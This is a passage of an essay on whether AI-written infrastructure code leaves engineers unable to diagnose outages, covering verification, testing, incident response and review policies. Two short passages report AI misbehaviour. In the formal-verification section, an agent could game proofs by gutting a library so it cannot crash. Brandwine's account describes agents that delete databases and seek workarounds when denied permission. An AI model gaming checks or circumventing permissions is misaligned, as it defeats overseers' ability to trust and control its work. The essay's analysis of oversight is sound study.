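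Some of Undo's other questions relate more closely to the loss of understanding. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before their teams have fully understood it. That is plausible, but few teams fully understood human-written code before releasing it either, and Undo's figure has no baseline for comparison. Engineers reportedly spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code, but there is no earlier figure for this either. 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had at some point led someone to misdiagnose a problem. This bears on the second question, since AI can slow a repair by sending engineers after the wrong cause, even in code that people wrote.

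Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* similarly reports that 89% of organisations have had an AI-related production incident, based on a survey of 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the US. Qodo, which sells tools for checking code, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Censuswide. The agreement with Undo adds little, because nearly any large company that uses AI will have had at least one such incident, a problem that affects both figures.

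For *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), New Relic asked the more useful question of whether AI-generated code leads to more incidents once it is running, and 78% of respondents said it does. New Relic sells monitoring software, and 96% of respondents considered the ability to monitor running software important for managing AI-generated code. An increase in incidents is at least a comparison, but it doesn't account for how many changes a team releases. If AI lets a team release twice as many changes, incidents can double even though each change is as safe as before. The rise in monthly incidents that Faros measured has the same weakness.

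### What incident reports would need to disclose

Public records are sometimes enough to answer the first question, when a company admits that an agent acted or gave advice. They are rarely enough to answer the second, because few companies describe how their engineers reached a diagnosis. They can't answer the third for a single outage, because nobody can rerun the day without AI. Woodruff's observation that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. It is still somewhat reassuring, because journalists have been looking for such cases and have obtained internal documents from Amazon and Microsoft. If AI-written code had clearly caused a string of major outages, some evidence would probably have leaked by now.

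A few additions to incident reports would make the questions much easier to answer:

- **Who or what wrote the faulty change.** The report should also say whether a person read the change before release. For an old defect, this means the original change and not just the event that set it off.
- **When engineers reached the right diagnosis.** Separate times for noticing the failure, finding its cause, writing a fix and restoring service would show how much of the delay could have come from poor understanding.
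- **Who knew the code.** Did the company still employ someone who could explain the faulty part, and how long did it take to reach them?
- **What misled people.** This includes outdated pages, wrong advice from AI tools and attempted repairs that made things worse.

To answer the third question, companies would also have to publish how many changes of each kind they made. Suppose that AI-written changes caused 12 of a company's 20 outages in a year. If AI wrote 60% of the company's changes, those changes caused outages at the same rate as the rest. If it wrote 30%, they caused outages at about three and a half times the rate of the rest. Even then, the company would need to compare changes that do similar work, because an agent that mostly corrects typing errors should cause fewer outages than engineers who redesign a database.

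Reports with these details could also help test Wheeler's prediction that teams that understand their systems poorly take longer to deal with new kinds of incident. Companies have reasons not to publish such reports, including lawsuits and embarrassment, and some may not have recorded which changes an agent wrote. Microsoft could answer the first question about its November outage in a sentence or two saying who wrote and reviewed the July fix, if somebody recorded it at the time.

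## Whether tests, proofs and AI tools can replace human understanding

Programmers stopped reading their compilers' machine code decades ago. One developer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed expected the same to happen with AI-written code. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because if nobody needs to read the code, it hardly matters how few people understand it. The sixth premise is that tests, proofs and AI tools can't replace human understanding when something new goes wrong.

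### Compilers and agents

A compiler starts from source code that already determines what the program does. If the code for the invented cloud company's control system sets the wait to 30 seconds, the machine code will wait 30 seconds. The compiler still makes thousands of choices, such as which part of the processor holds the number, but the rules of the language allow only those that preserve the program's behaviour. Engineers can therefore ignore these choices unless they need the program to run faster.

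Suppose the engineers instead ask an agent for a program that replaces servers when they stop responding. The request doesn't specify how long to wait, what counts as a response, or what to do if half the servers go silent at once. The agent has to decide all of this, and each decision changes what the program does. Unless the agent writes its decisions down elsewhere, they exist only in the code, so an engineer who doesn't read the code doesn't know what the company is running. An agent may also answer the same request differently each time, but that matters less, because even a consistent agent would have to fill in whatever the request left out.

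Compilers also have many bugs, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. But millions of programs go through the same compiler, so somebody usually notices a bug, and one fix corrects the translation for everyone. The developers of the C compiler CompCert even proved that it translates correctly, an early success of large-scale formal verification according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Nobody could prove the same about an agent that works from a vague request, because the request doesn't define a correct result.

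The comparison between an AI agent and a compiler works best when the agent also starts from a precise text. Claude's translation of Bun from Zig to Rust was close to a compiler's job, since the old code determined what the new code should do and a million checks could show where the new code was wrong. The comparison also works where mistakes do little harm. In *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026), an engineer lists four kinds of software whose code people don't need to read: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation and cyberattacks. The first three can tolerate failure and the fourth is meant to do damage, but infrastructure software belongs to none of these groups.

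For new infrastructure code, people would need a specification as precise as source code and a way to check the AI's work against it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) proposes using proofs for this check. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer AI code with such a proof to handwritten code. Most teams use tests for now.

### What tests leave out

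A test runs a program in a chosen situation and compares the result with the right one. Suppose someone asks an agent to keep the last seven backups for each customer. The agent misreads this and writes code that keeps the last seven backups in total. It also writes a test that creates ten backups for one customer and confirms that seven remain. The test passes because both readings give the same result when there is only one customer. The company finds out when a second customer's backups push out the first's. Another person or model might have tested two customers, but the model that misread the request was less likely to, because it would first have had to check its own reading.

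Automatic tools can try far more situations than people think of. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes, but it wouldn't detect a program deleting the wrong backups without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs like this, which break the unwritten rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore find some of the bugs that fuzzers miss, if it can work out the unwritten rules.

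Good tests also contain a lot of human understanding. Programmers often add one after a failure, so the thousands of tests that agents relied on to rewrite curl in Rust are partly a record of what has gone wrong with curl over the years. A program that an AI wrote last month has no such record, so its tests are based on the model's predictions of what could go wrong.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

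Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in all cases, whereas tests check only some. Until recently, verification took too much work for almost any project. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, which took about two person-years to build and another 20 to verify.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company, in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method and criticise it. Each proof involves these steps:

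1. The project takes a library and its existing fuzz harness, a short program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the library.
2. It compiles both into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
3. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove, which is essentially that the program never crashes.
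4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and the process starts again with the new program.

A finished proof guarantees that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The project proved 239 harnesses this way and found hundreds of bugs, some appearing only with inputs of tens of megabytes that a fuzzer would be unlikely to try.

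An agent could cheat by patching a library so that it does almost nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log for auditing. Software generated the statement to be proved, so Claude couldn't weaken it to make the proof easier.

### What one of these proofs misses

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls the library in only one way. They illustrate this with an invented library that opens some data, reads from it and closes it. The library should limit each read to the remaining data, but it mistakenly uses the total size as the limit. Suppose a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, leaving 24, and then asks for another 40. The library copies those 24 and 16 more from beyond the end, which could contain somebody's password. The harness reads only once, so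 a proof that the harness never crashes is correct, but programs that read twice can still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have built them for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to prove because the proof must cover sequences of any length, so the researchers have published them as a challenge to others.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs also don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, or faulty hardware. These gaps matter for infrastructure, since most servers run many tasks at once. Others may soon close some of them. Most servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof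 that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

Comparing a few weeks for 123 libraries with 20 person-years for one kernel exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. But Claude can prove stronger properties too. OpenNET reports that the same project proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard.

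AI agents wrote lean-zip, a zlib library, in the language Lean and proved properties of it. The main theorem states that compressing data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude test the library over a weekend without telling it about the proofs. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part that reads zip files, about which the agents had proved nothing. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on.

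The post compares this with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in the unproved part of CompCert but none in its proved optimisation stages. Proofs therefore seem to work very well for the code and the property they cover. The bug in the runtime also illustrates the fifth premise, because a fault in a shared foundation affects even programs proved correct.

### A statement worth proving

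In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by hand. Mathematicians trust it because a computer checked every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and because they can read the statement it proves. That statement fits into a sentence: apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where a certain function equals zero has a real part of one half. People had already written it in Lean, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so mathematicians didn't have to rely on Claude's version. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) similarly needed 13 million lines to prove a one-line statement.

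Most software has no such statement. Keles compares a program to a car, with the database as the engine and the user interface as the seat. Engineers can define fairly exactly what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. The comparison suggests that infrastructure software is easier to specify, because compression, encryption and databases are all more like the engine.

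It's harder to say what the invented cloud company's control system should do. The rule "replace dead servers and leave healthy ones alone" isn't precise enough, because a server that stops responding could be either, and telling them apart depends on how long the network switches take to restart. A proof that the system waits exactly 30 seconds wouldn't show whether 30 seconds is a good choice. The company would do better to prove that the system never replaces more than 5% of its servers in ten minutes without a person's approval. Then even an engineer who knew nothing about the switches could shorten the wait without risking thousands of servers. But someone has to understand the system well enough to see that this is the property to prove.

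A model could write both the statement to be proved and the proof, but the published results are not encouraging. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the data store Etcd keeps its machines in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. The leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real program. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

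An example from Tolmach and Klaus shows how a false claim can pass a proof checker without anyone noticing. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model turned this into a formal statement but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from a condition that is never met, so a checker would accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that it takes expertise, but the studies they cite are other people's.

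Projects that take verification seriously have people read the statements being proved. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proofs about a processor design, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved parts of the library that contained the xz backdoor, while people kept control of the specifications. Reading 500 lines is far less work than reading a whole system, so this approach does replace some human understanding. But the memory-safety proofs wouldn't have stopped the backdoor, because it didn't need a memory error in the decoder.

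Proofs also help less with software than with mathematics, because software has to keep changing, and people sometimes have to repair it during an outage.

### Bugs that depend on timing

Cloud systems have many machines that send each other messages, and a bug may appear only when the messages arrive in a particular order. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026), an announcement by Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that when three machines use a standard method called Paxos to agree on a single value, their messages can arrive in over 90,000 different orders, even if none are lost. AWS handles so many requests that one-in-a-million errors happen thousands of times a second.

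Project C2 combines language models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse what a program can do. AWS tried it on 22 popular open-source projects and found over 800 bugs, including race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The bugs tended to be in code that handles errors and failures. That code runs rarely, but a bug in it can turn a small fault into a large one.

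AWS says the method finds bugs that even the most advanced models miss. AWS has a reason to emphasise this, because it plans to offer the method to more customers. But Category Labs, which is verifying critical parts of a blockchain called Monad, also reports finding bugs that a thorough review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

Brooker doesn't think people would do better than the models, since no human developer could consider all those orders either. For such bugs, automated reasoning does something that human understanding never did well, which weakens the sixth premise. But these tools mainly help before a failure, and the premise is about what happens when they miss something.

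### Rebuilding lost source code

The best evidence that AI can recover lost understanding comes from video games. Companies sell games as machine code, without the names and comments that make source code readable. Teams of hobbyists used to spend years writing source code that would produce the same game. By October 2026 AI agents were doing this for them, and the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, 2026). If agents can rebuild source code from machine code, they can probably also explain a badly documented Rust file.

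The task suits agents unusually well, though. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that agents can automatically check their result against the original game and keep trying until it matches. In an outage there may be no correct version to compare with, because the running program is itself wrong. Even a perfect match recovers only what the program does. If the cloud company lost its source code, an agent could recover the number 30 from the machine code but not the reason for it. And unless someone studies the new source code, people won't understand the program any better.

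### Finding faults in running services

On New Year's Eve 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning errors to some users, and Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, asked Claude Code to investigate. By Palcuie's account, it traced the errors within seconds to the code that processes images. It then noticed that 200 accounts were each sending 22 images at the same moment, and found about 4,000 accounts created at the same time. Claude Code had found that fraud was causing the errors, while Palcuie, though experienced, would have recorded a bug and missed the fraud. This is only one incident, and Palcuie works for the company that makes the tool.

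PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, says that agents can already sort alerts, connect signals from different systems and summarise events faster than a person can scan five dashboards. It expects agents to start making repairs soon. Google is also building agents for on-call work, according to its *AI in SRE*.

Some of the evidence against relying on AI tools is out of date. Slides from a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association, cite a test on 335 real failures from three companies' systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of measurements. The best agent identified the cause of 11.34% of the failures. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result doesn't show what agents could do at the end of 2026. Models in the test also gave confident explanations whether or not they were right. That problem may last longer, and a confident wrong answer can send engineers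 to the wrong system for hours.

In a newer assessment, Brooker writes that in AWS's experience, even agents using the leading models can't diagnose and fix problems caused by subtle bugs in distributed systems. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and AWS sells an alternative. But AWS runs one of the largest clouds, and because it also sells AI agents, it has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

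Someone usually has to confirm the faults that AI finds. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had managed to review about 6,000. The best models' scores on one test of finding vulnerabilities rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Scores like these could eventually make people willing to skip the check. Curl's maintainers would have been wrong to skip it in November, when one of the patches from Anthropic's scanner would have added the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

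### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Relying on AI for the easier failures could also make people worse at the harder ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought that automation makes people bad at both jobs, for several reasons:

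- People can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens.
- Skills fade without practice, and operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results.
- Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
- Automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

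The final irony is that the most reliable automatic systems may need the best-trained operators, because those operators get the least practice.

All of this applies to software. An agent that restarts a service whenever it runs low on memory keeps customers happy but hides that the restarts have gone from once a month to once an hour. Great Circle (2026) gives the example of an engineer who would have noticed a discrepancy because they had been troubleshooting the same service the week before. If an AI tool had done that troubleshooting, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy. InfoQ (2026) describes a discussion of the "leftover principle", which is Bainbridge's point about designers. Under this principle, as AI takes the routine incidents, people are left with the unusual and ambiguous ones, and join them only after the AI has tried and failed.

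An invented example shows why a company might not see this coming. Suppose that a team of ten engineers handles 100 incidents a year, of which 90 are routine and take an hour each, and 10 are hard and take four hours each. An agent then takes over the routine ones and fixes each in five minutes. The engineers get so little practice that the hard ones now take them eight hours:

Before: 90 × 1 hour + 10 × 4 hours = 130 hours of disruption

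After: 90 × 1/12 hour + 10 × 8 hours = 87.5 hours of disruption

Total disruption falls by about a third, so the company's figures look better. But each hard incident lasts twice as long, and the average engineer handles one incident a year instead of ten. PagerDuty similarly predicts that AI code review will be "better on average and worse in the tail", and the argument about infrastructure concerns the tail, meaning the rare, hard incidents.

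Bainbridge also noticed, in a passage quoted in a talk published by InfoQ, that former manual operators were watching over the first generation of automated plants. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators wouldn't have. Most engineers who supervise agents in 2026 learned to debug without them. If AI-run systems seem easy to rescue now, that may be partly because these engineers have skills that the next generation won't have had the chance to learn.

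One good objection is that Bainbridge was writing about machines that followed fixed rules and needed a person for anything unexpected. If agents become better than people at handling unexpected failures too, no incidents will be left for people to handle. Another is that engineers don't have to learn only from practice. An engineer who asks an agent to explain each repair may learn faster than one who spends the night reading logs. People who apply Bainbridge's argument to AI are predicting from their experience of incidents. To test their predictions, a company could give some engineers the routine incidents and others only those that agents can't resolve, then compare the two groups on simulated failures a year later.

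### When the AI fails too

An AI tool can't help with an outage that also stops the tool. In the New Year's Eve incident, Claude Code still worked while Opus 4.5 was failing for some users. If the fault had been in something both relied on, Palcuie would have had to look for it without Claude Code. Claude Code also runs on Bun, so a bad enough fault in Bun could disable the agent that wrote most of Bun's code. Engineers could also lose the tool if an outage took down the cloud that runs the model or the system they use to log in.

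If an AI service is unavailable 1% of the time and its failures are unrelated to a company's own, the company will be without it in about one outage in a hundred. If both run on the same cloud, the service could be unavailable during most of the company's worst outages. The company can prevent much of this by keeping an older version of the tool, or a smaller model on its own machines. It has to arrange this before the outage, and people who rarely work without AI may not think of it. They would also find it harder to get help from colleagues. Sylvain Kalache, in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), describes the traditional first step as sitting down with whoever wrote the broken code, but that person may have only prompted an AI.

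A second weakness appears earlier, when a single model writes the code, the tests and the review, because the tests and the review may miss the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a company's changes contain a serious mistake, and that the tests and the review each catch 80% of such mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, 20 mistakes get past the tests and 4 of those also get past the review. If the review misses exactly what the tests missed, all 20 reach live systems. The real number is probably in between. Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so using models from different companies helps less than one would hope.

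Proof checkers such as Rocq don't have this weakness, because they accept or reject a proof by fixed rules, regardless of how Claude interprets the code. That's a good reason to prefer proofs to a second AI reviewer wherever somebody can state the right property. But if the model that wrote the code also writes the property, it can make the same mistake in both, and the checker will still accept the proof.

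### Which failures are left to people

| Kind of failure | What can replace human understanding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An old fault returns | A test from the last time | New versions of the fault |
| An unusual input crashes a library | Fuzzing, or a proof that covers all inputs up to a set size | Ways of using the library that the proof leaves out |
| Messages arrive in a rare order | Automated reasoning before release | Parts of the system that nobody has modelled |
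| A running service fails in a familiar way | AI tools, often faster than people | Cases where the AI is confident and wrong |
| The code does what someone asked for, but the request was wrong | Very little, unless someone has stated the right goal elsewhere | Most cases |
| Several systems fail together in a new way | AI tools, if they still work | Possibly the most serious cases |

The sixth premise is too strong as a general claim. For the failures in the first four rows, the substitutes already do much of what human understanding did, and they can handle crashes and rare message orders better than people ever did. The premise is much more plausible for the failures in the last two rows, which are the ones the argument about infrastructure concerns. A single fault can move from one row to another. A load test on the newest servers might have caught Microsoft's lock defect in July, but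 by the night of 12 November engineers had to work out why most of the gateway servers were failing at once.

The last row also has the weakest evidence. Brooker's judgement concerns subtle bugs in distributed systems, the benchmark with 335 failures used a model from 2024, and no published test seems to have measured how well the agents of late 2026 diagnose large, unfamiliar outages. If they are good at it, the premise will be false for most purposes, and companies will mainly have to make sure that the agents keep running when other systems fail.

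## Practices and rules that keep people able to explain the code

No published test shows that AI can diagnose a large, unfamiliar outage, so companies still have a reason to employ people who can. But those people need time to learn code that an agent may have finished in minutes. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed writing by practitioners and found many suggestions for keeping up. Most of the advice comes from experience, and hardly anyone has measured whether it works.

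### Changes small enough to read

The simplest proposal is to limit the size of each change. One developer in the review never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Others split a large task into steps and check each step before starting the next. Small changes also help during an outage, because engineers can undo one change without losing the rest.

Keeping changes small slows development. Claude's translation of Bun added over a million lines in 11 days, which would have been at least 2,500 pull requests of 400 lines each. Small changes can also hide a poor design, since a reviewer may approve twenty sensible changes without looking at how they fit together.

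Some older evidence supports keeping changes small. SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and recommended a limit of 400 lines per review, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. But that study only counted defects, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams that keep AI-written changes small understand their systems any better a year later.

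### Explaining a change before merging it

A comprehension gate stops developers from merging a change until they can explain how it normally works, how it could fail and why they chose this approach. One source in the review recommends that at least one person fully understand every AI-generated change before it goes live. Another describes setting up a coding agent to quiz developers about their code and block the commit until they can answer.

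Suppose an engineer at the invented cloud company proposes cutting the 30-second wait to 10. A reviewer asks what would happen if a healthy server went silent for 15 seconds, and the engineer realises that the system would replace it. The review catches this problem only if the reviewer knows enough to ask. An agent that has seen only the code might ask where the number is used without mentioning the network switches.

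The gate takes up both people's time, and written answers are easy to fake. Stenberg suspects that some of curl's contributors submit AI-generated explanations because they don't understand their own changes. A conversation is harder to fake but difficult to arrange when a project's volunteers live in many time zones. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember material better after answering questions about it than after rereading it, so a gate could plausibly help. However, no experiment appears to have compared software teams with and without one.

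### Writing down the reasons

Many teams keep architecture decision records, short notes on what they decided, why, and what else they considered. The cloud company's record could read: "Switches take up to 20 seconds to restart. We wait 30 so that healthy servers can come back. Check this if we replace the switches." Somebody could write that in two minutes, and it would give engineers the reason for the 30-second wait, which they can't learn from the code.

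Keeping the records accurate takes more work than writing them. An outdated wiki page misled the agent in Amazon's March incident, and people could trust an outdated decision record in the same way. A test that simulates a 20-second restart would help, because it fails if someone shortens the wait too far.

The evidence on whether records preserve understanding is anecdotal and mixed. Naur's group B had thorough documentation and still misunderstood the compiler, while agents with curl's documentation and tests reproduced most of curl. Written reasons may also make agents safer. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes agents that settle on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, telling such an agent that it lacks permission only makes it look for another way, and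 explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works much better, though Brandwine gives no figures.

### Practising repairs without AI

Some practitioners regularly write code without AI to keep up their skills. People who run services can practice in a similar way by diagnosing simulated failures or replaying old outages. Google has long trained its on-call engineers with such drills, which it calls the Wheel of Misfortune. A company that switched off its AI tools for some drills would also learn how well its engineers cope when those tools fail.

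The closest evidence comes from aviation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom used them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Diagnosing an outage is mostly mental work, so skill at it may fade too. The study didn't test whether drills would restore such skills.

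Half a day of drills a month for ten engineers takes 60 working days a year. Drills on invented systems would maintain only general skill, so the engineers would have to practise on the company's own code to reduce comprehension debt.

### Having AI teach the code

One proposal is to have AI explain unfamiliar code, quiz developers and generate video tours of a project. This proposal has the best evidence, though there isn't much of it. The supervised trial with 211 people suggests that asking AI for explanations helps people learn, but it didn't measure how well they understood code they had produced.

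The map in Vibe-GUIDE is a more direct attempt. It shows a project as up to eight blocks, each standing for something the software does, with arrows between them. Blocks blink while the agent works on the corresponding files, and clicking one brings up an explanation. In the experiment by Chou and colleagues, the groups with and without the map each earned 44 points in total on the main comprehension test, but for different things:

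| Points earned by all eight developers | With the map | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| How parts of the project relate | 37 | 27 |
| Exactly where something is in the code | 7 | 17 |

In an outage that spreads between systems, knowing the relationships would probably be more useful than knowing the location, which a search can find. Developers without the map also took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it hardly slowed down. The groups were so small that the differences in points could easily be due to chance, though the difference in pace is less likely to be.

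But both groups did badly. The median score was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, even though everyone had passed every test and could look at the project while answering. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, and a better view of the project doesn't help much if people have no reason to look at it.

AI also can't reliably explain a decision if nobody recorded the reasons for it. An agent asked why the wait is 30 seconds may invent a convincing but false explanation, and the team could then accept it. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues therefore treats generated explanations as a starting point and leaves the team to decide what to believe.

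### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Under the Linux kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, adopted before its maintainers dropped the AI tag, contributors should understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and shouldn't submit a change if they can't. A person, not an AI agent, must add the sign-off line that certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, and must take full responsibility for the patch.

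LLVM, a set of tools that compilers for many languages depend on, adopted a similar policy in early 2026. Contributors must read AI-generated code before asking anyone to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bars them from using AI on tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach newcomers the project. This protects one of the ways people become maintainers.

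These are in effect comprehension gates, and they depend on reviewers having time to question contributors, which the kernel's overwhelmed networking maintainers may not have. Reviewers could use the tag to see which patches to ask harder questions about, though it never showed whether a contributor understood the patch.

Other projects have banned or restricted AI contributions. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned them in April 2024. A month later the operating system NetBSD began requiring written permission from its core team for AI-generated code, and in June 2025 QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decided to refuse such code. NetBSD and QEMU were mainly worried about copyright, and Gentoo also cited quality and ethics, so understanding was not the main reason for these rules.

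If contributors obey a ban on AI-written code, a person has at least written each change. But the project gives up useful fixes and can't reliably detect people who break the rule. A ban may even make things worse if contributors hide their use of AI, because the reviewer will then assume that the author knows the code.

### Amazon's disputed rule

The best-known rule on AI-written code may never have taken effect. In March 2026, after the outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and other coverage repeated this. As reported, the rule applied to the shopping site's teams and did not cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes or code written without AI.

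Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for *every* AI-assisted change. A new rule requiring approval for some of those changes would be consistent with the narrower denial but not the broader one.

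Amazon seems to have tightened its rules for all changes to its most important retail systems, whether or not AI was involved. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change. Engineers also had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and an automated system that enforced the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called this "controlled friction".

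This may have suited the problem better than a rule about AI. According to the same documents, the outage on 5 March, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, came from a change released without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Adding a second approver doesn't help if engineers can skip approval. The 90 days would have ended in June, but Amazon does not appear to have published results or said whether it kept the requirements.

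In October, Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers. Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers, explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026) that the company wants to judge engineers by long-term results. Terkowitz calls counts of AI use and code changes "deeply flawed" but says they have matched results well so far. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the memo as a warning that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work.

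According to the memo, an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a delicate piece of code should document why and tell colleagues and their manager. The memo calls this "a finding, not a failing". But Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the memo also recommends watching the 10% of teams that use AI least, so engineers may doubt that such findings are welcome.

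The guideline could protect understanding a little by reducing the pressure to produce code quickly. Judging people by results won't reliably protect it, because a team can deliver good results for years before a failure shows what the team has forgotten. Terkowitz acknowledges that long-term results arrive late and are hard to measure.

### Why approvals wear out

Brandwine doubts that human approval works for long. In a mid-2026 interview with The Register, which Hembree (2026) quotes at length in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Brandwine compares approvers to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day. After enough false alarms, they stop responding and eventually miss a real emergency. Brandwine says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

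This describes approving actions, such as letting an agent delete a file. Code review is slower and gives a person more to think about, but it can become just as repetitive. If one change in 200 has a serious fault and a reviewer approves 20 a day, the reviewer will encounter a serious fault about once every two working weeks, so on most days reading carefully will have the same result as clicking "approve" without reading.

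Approval also doesn't scale with output. Imagine a team of six junior engineers who each submit five changes a week, and two senior engineers who need half an hour to review a change properly:

6 engineers × 5 changes × 0.5 hours = 15 hours a week, or 7.5 for each senior engineer

If AI triples the number of changes, each of the two senior engineers spends 22.5 hours a week reviewing instead of 7.5. If both have to approve every change, each spends 45 hours, more than a normal working week. If they divide the changes but still have only 7.5 hours each, they can spend ten minutes on each change. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* makes the related complaint that Amazon wanted more oversight with fewer people.

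Lawmakers can make the same mistake. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, without considering whether people and machines work well together. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, IBM warns of "liability laundering", in which the person is there mainly to take the blame.

### What could replace blanket approval

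Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells services for running agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. Brandwine may still be right about attention, but Amazon's interest is a reason to look at alternatives to dropping review.

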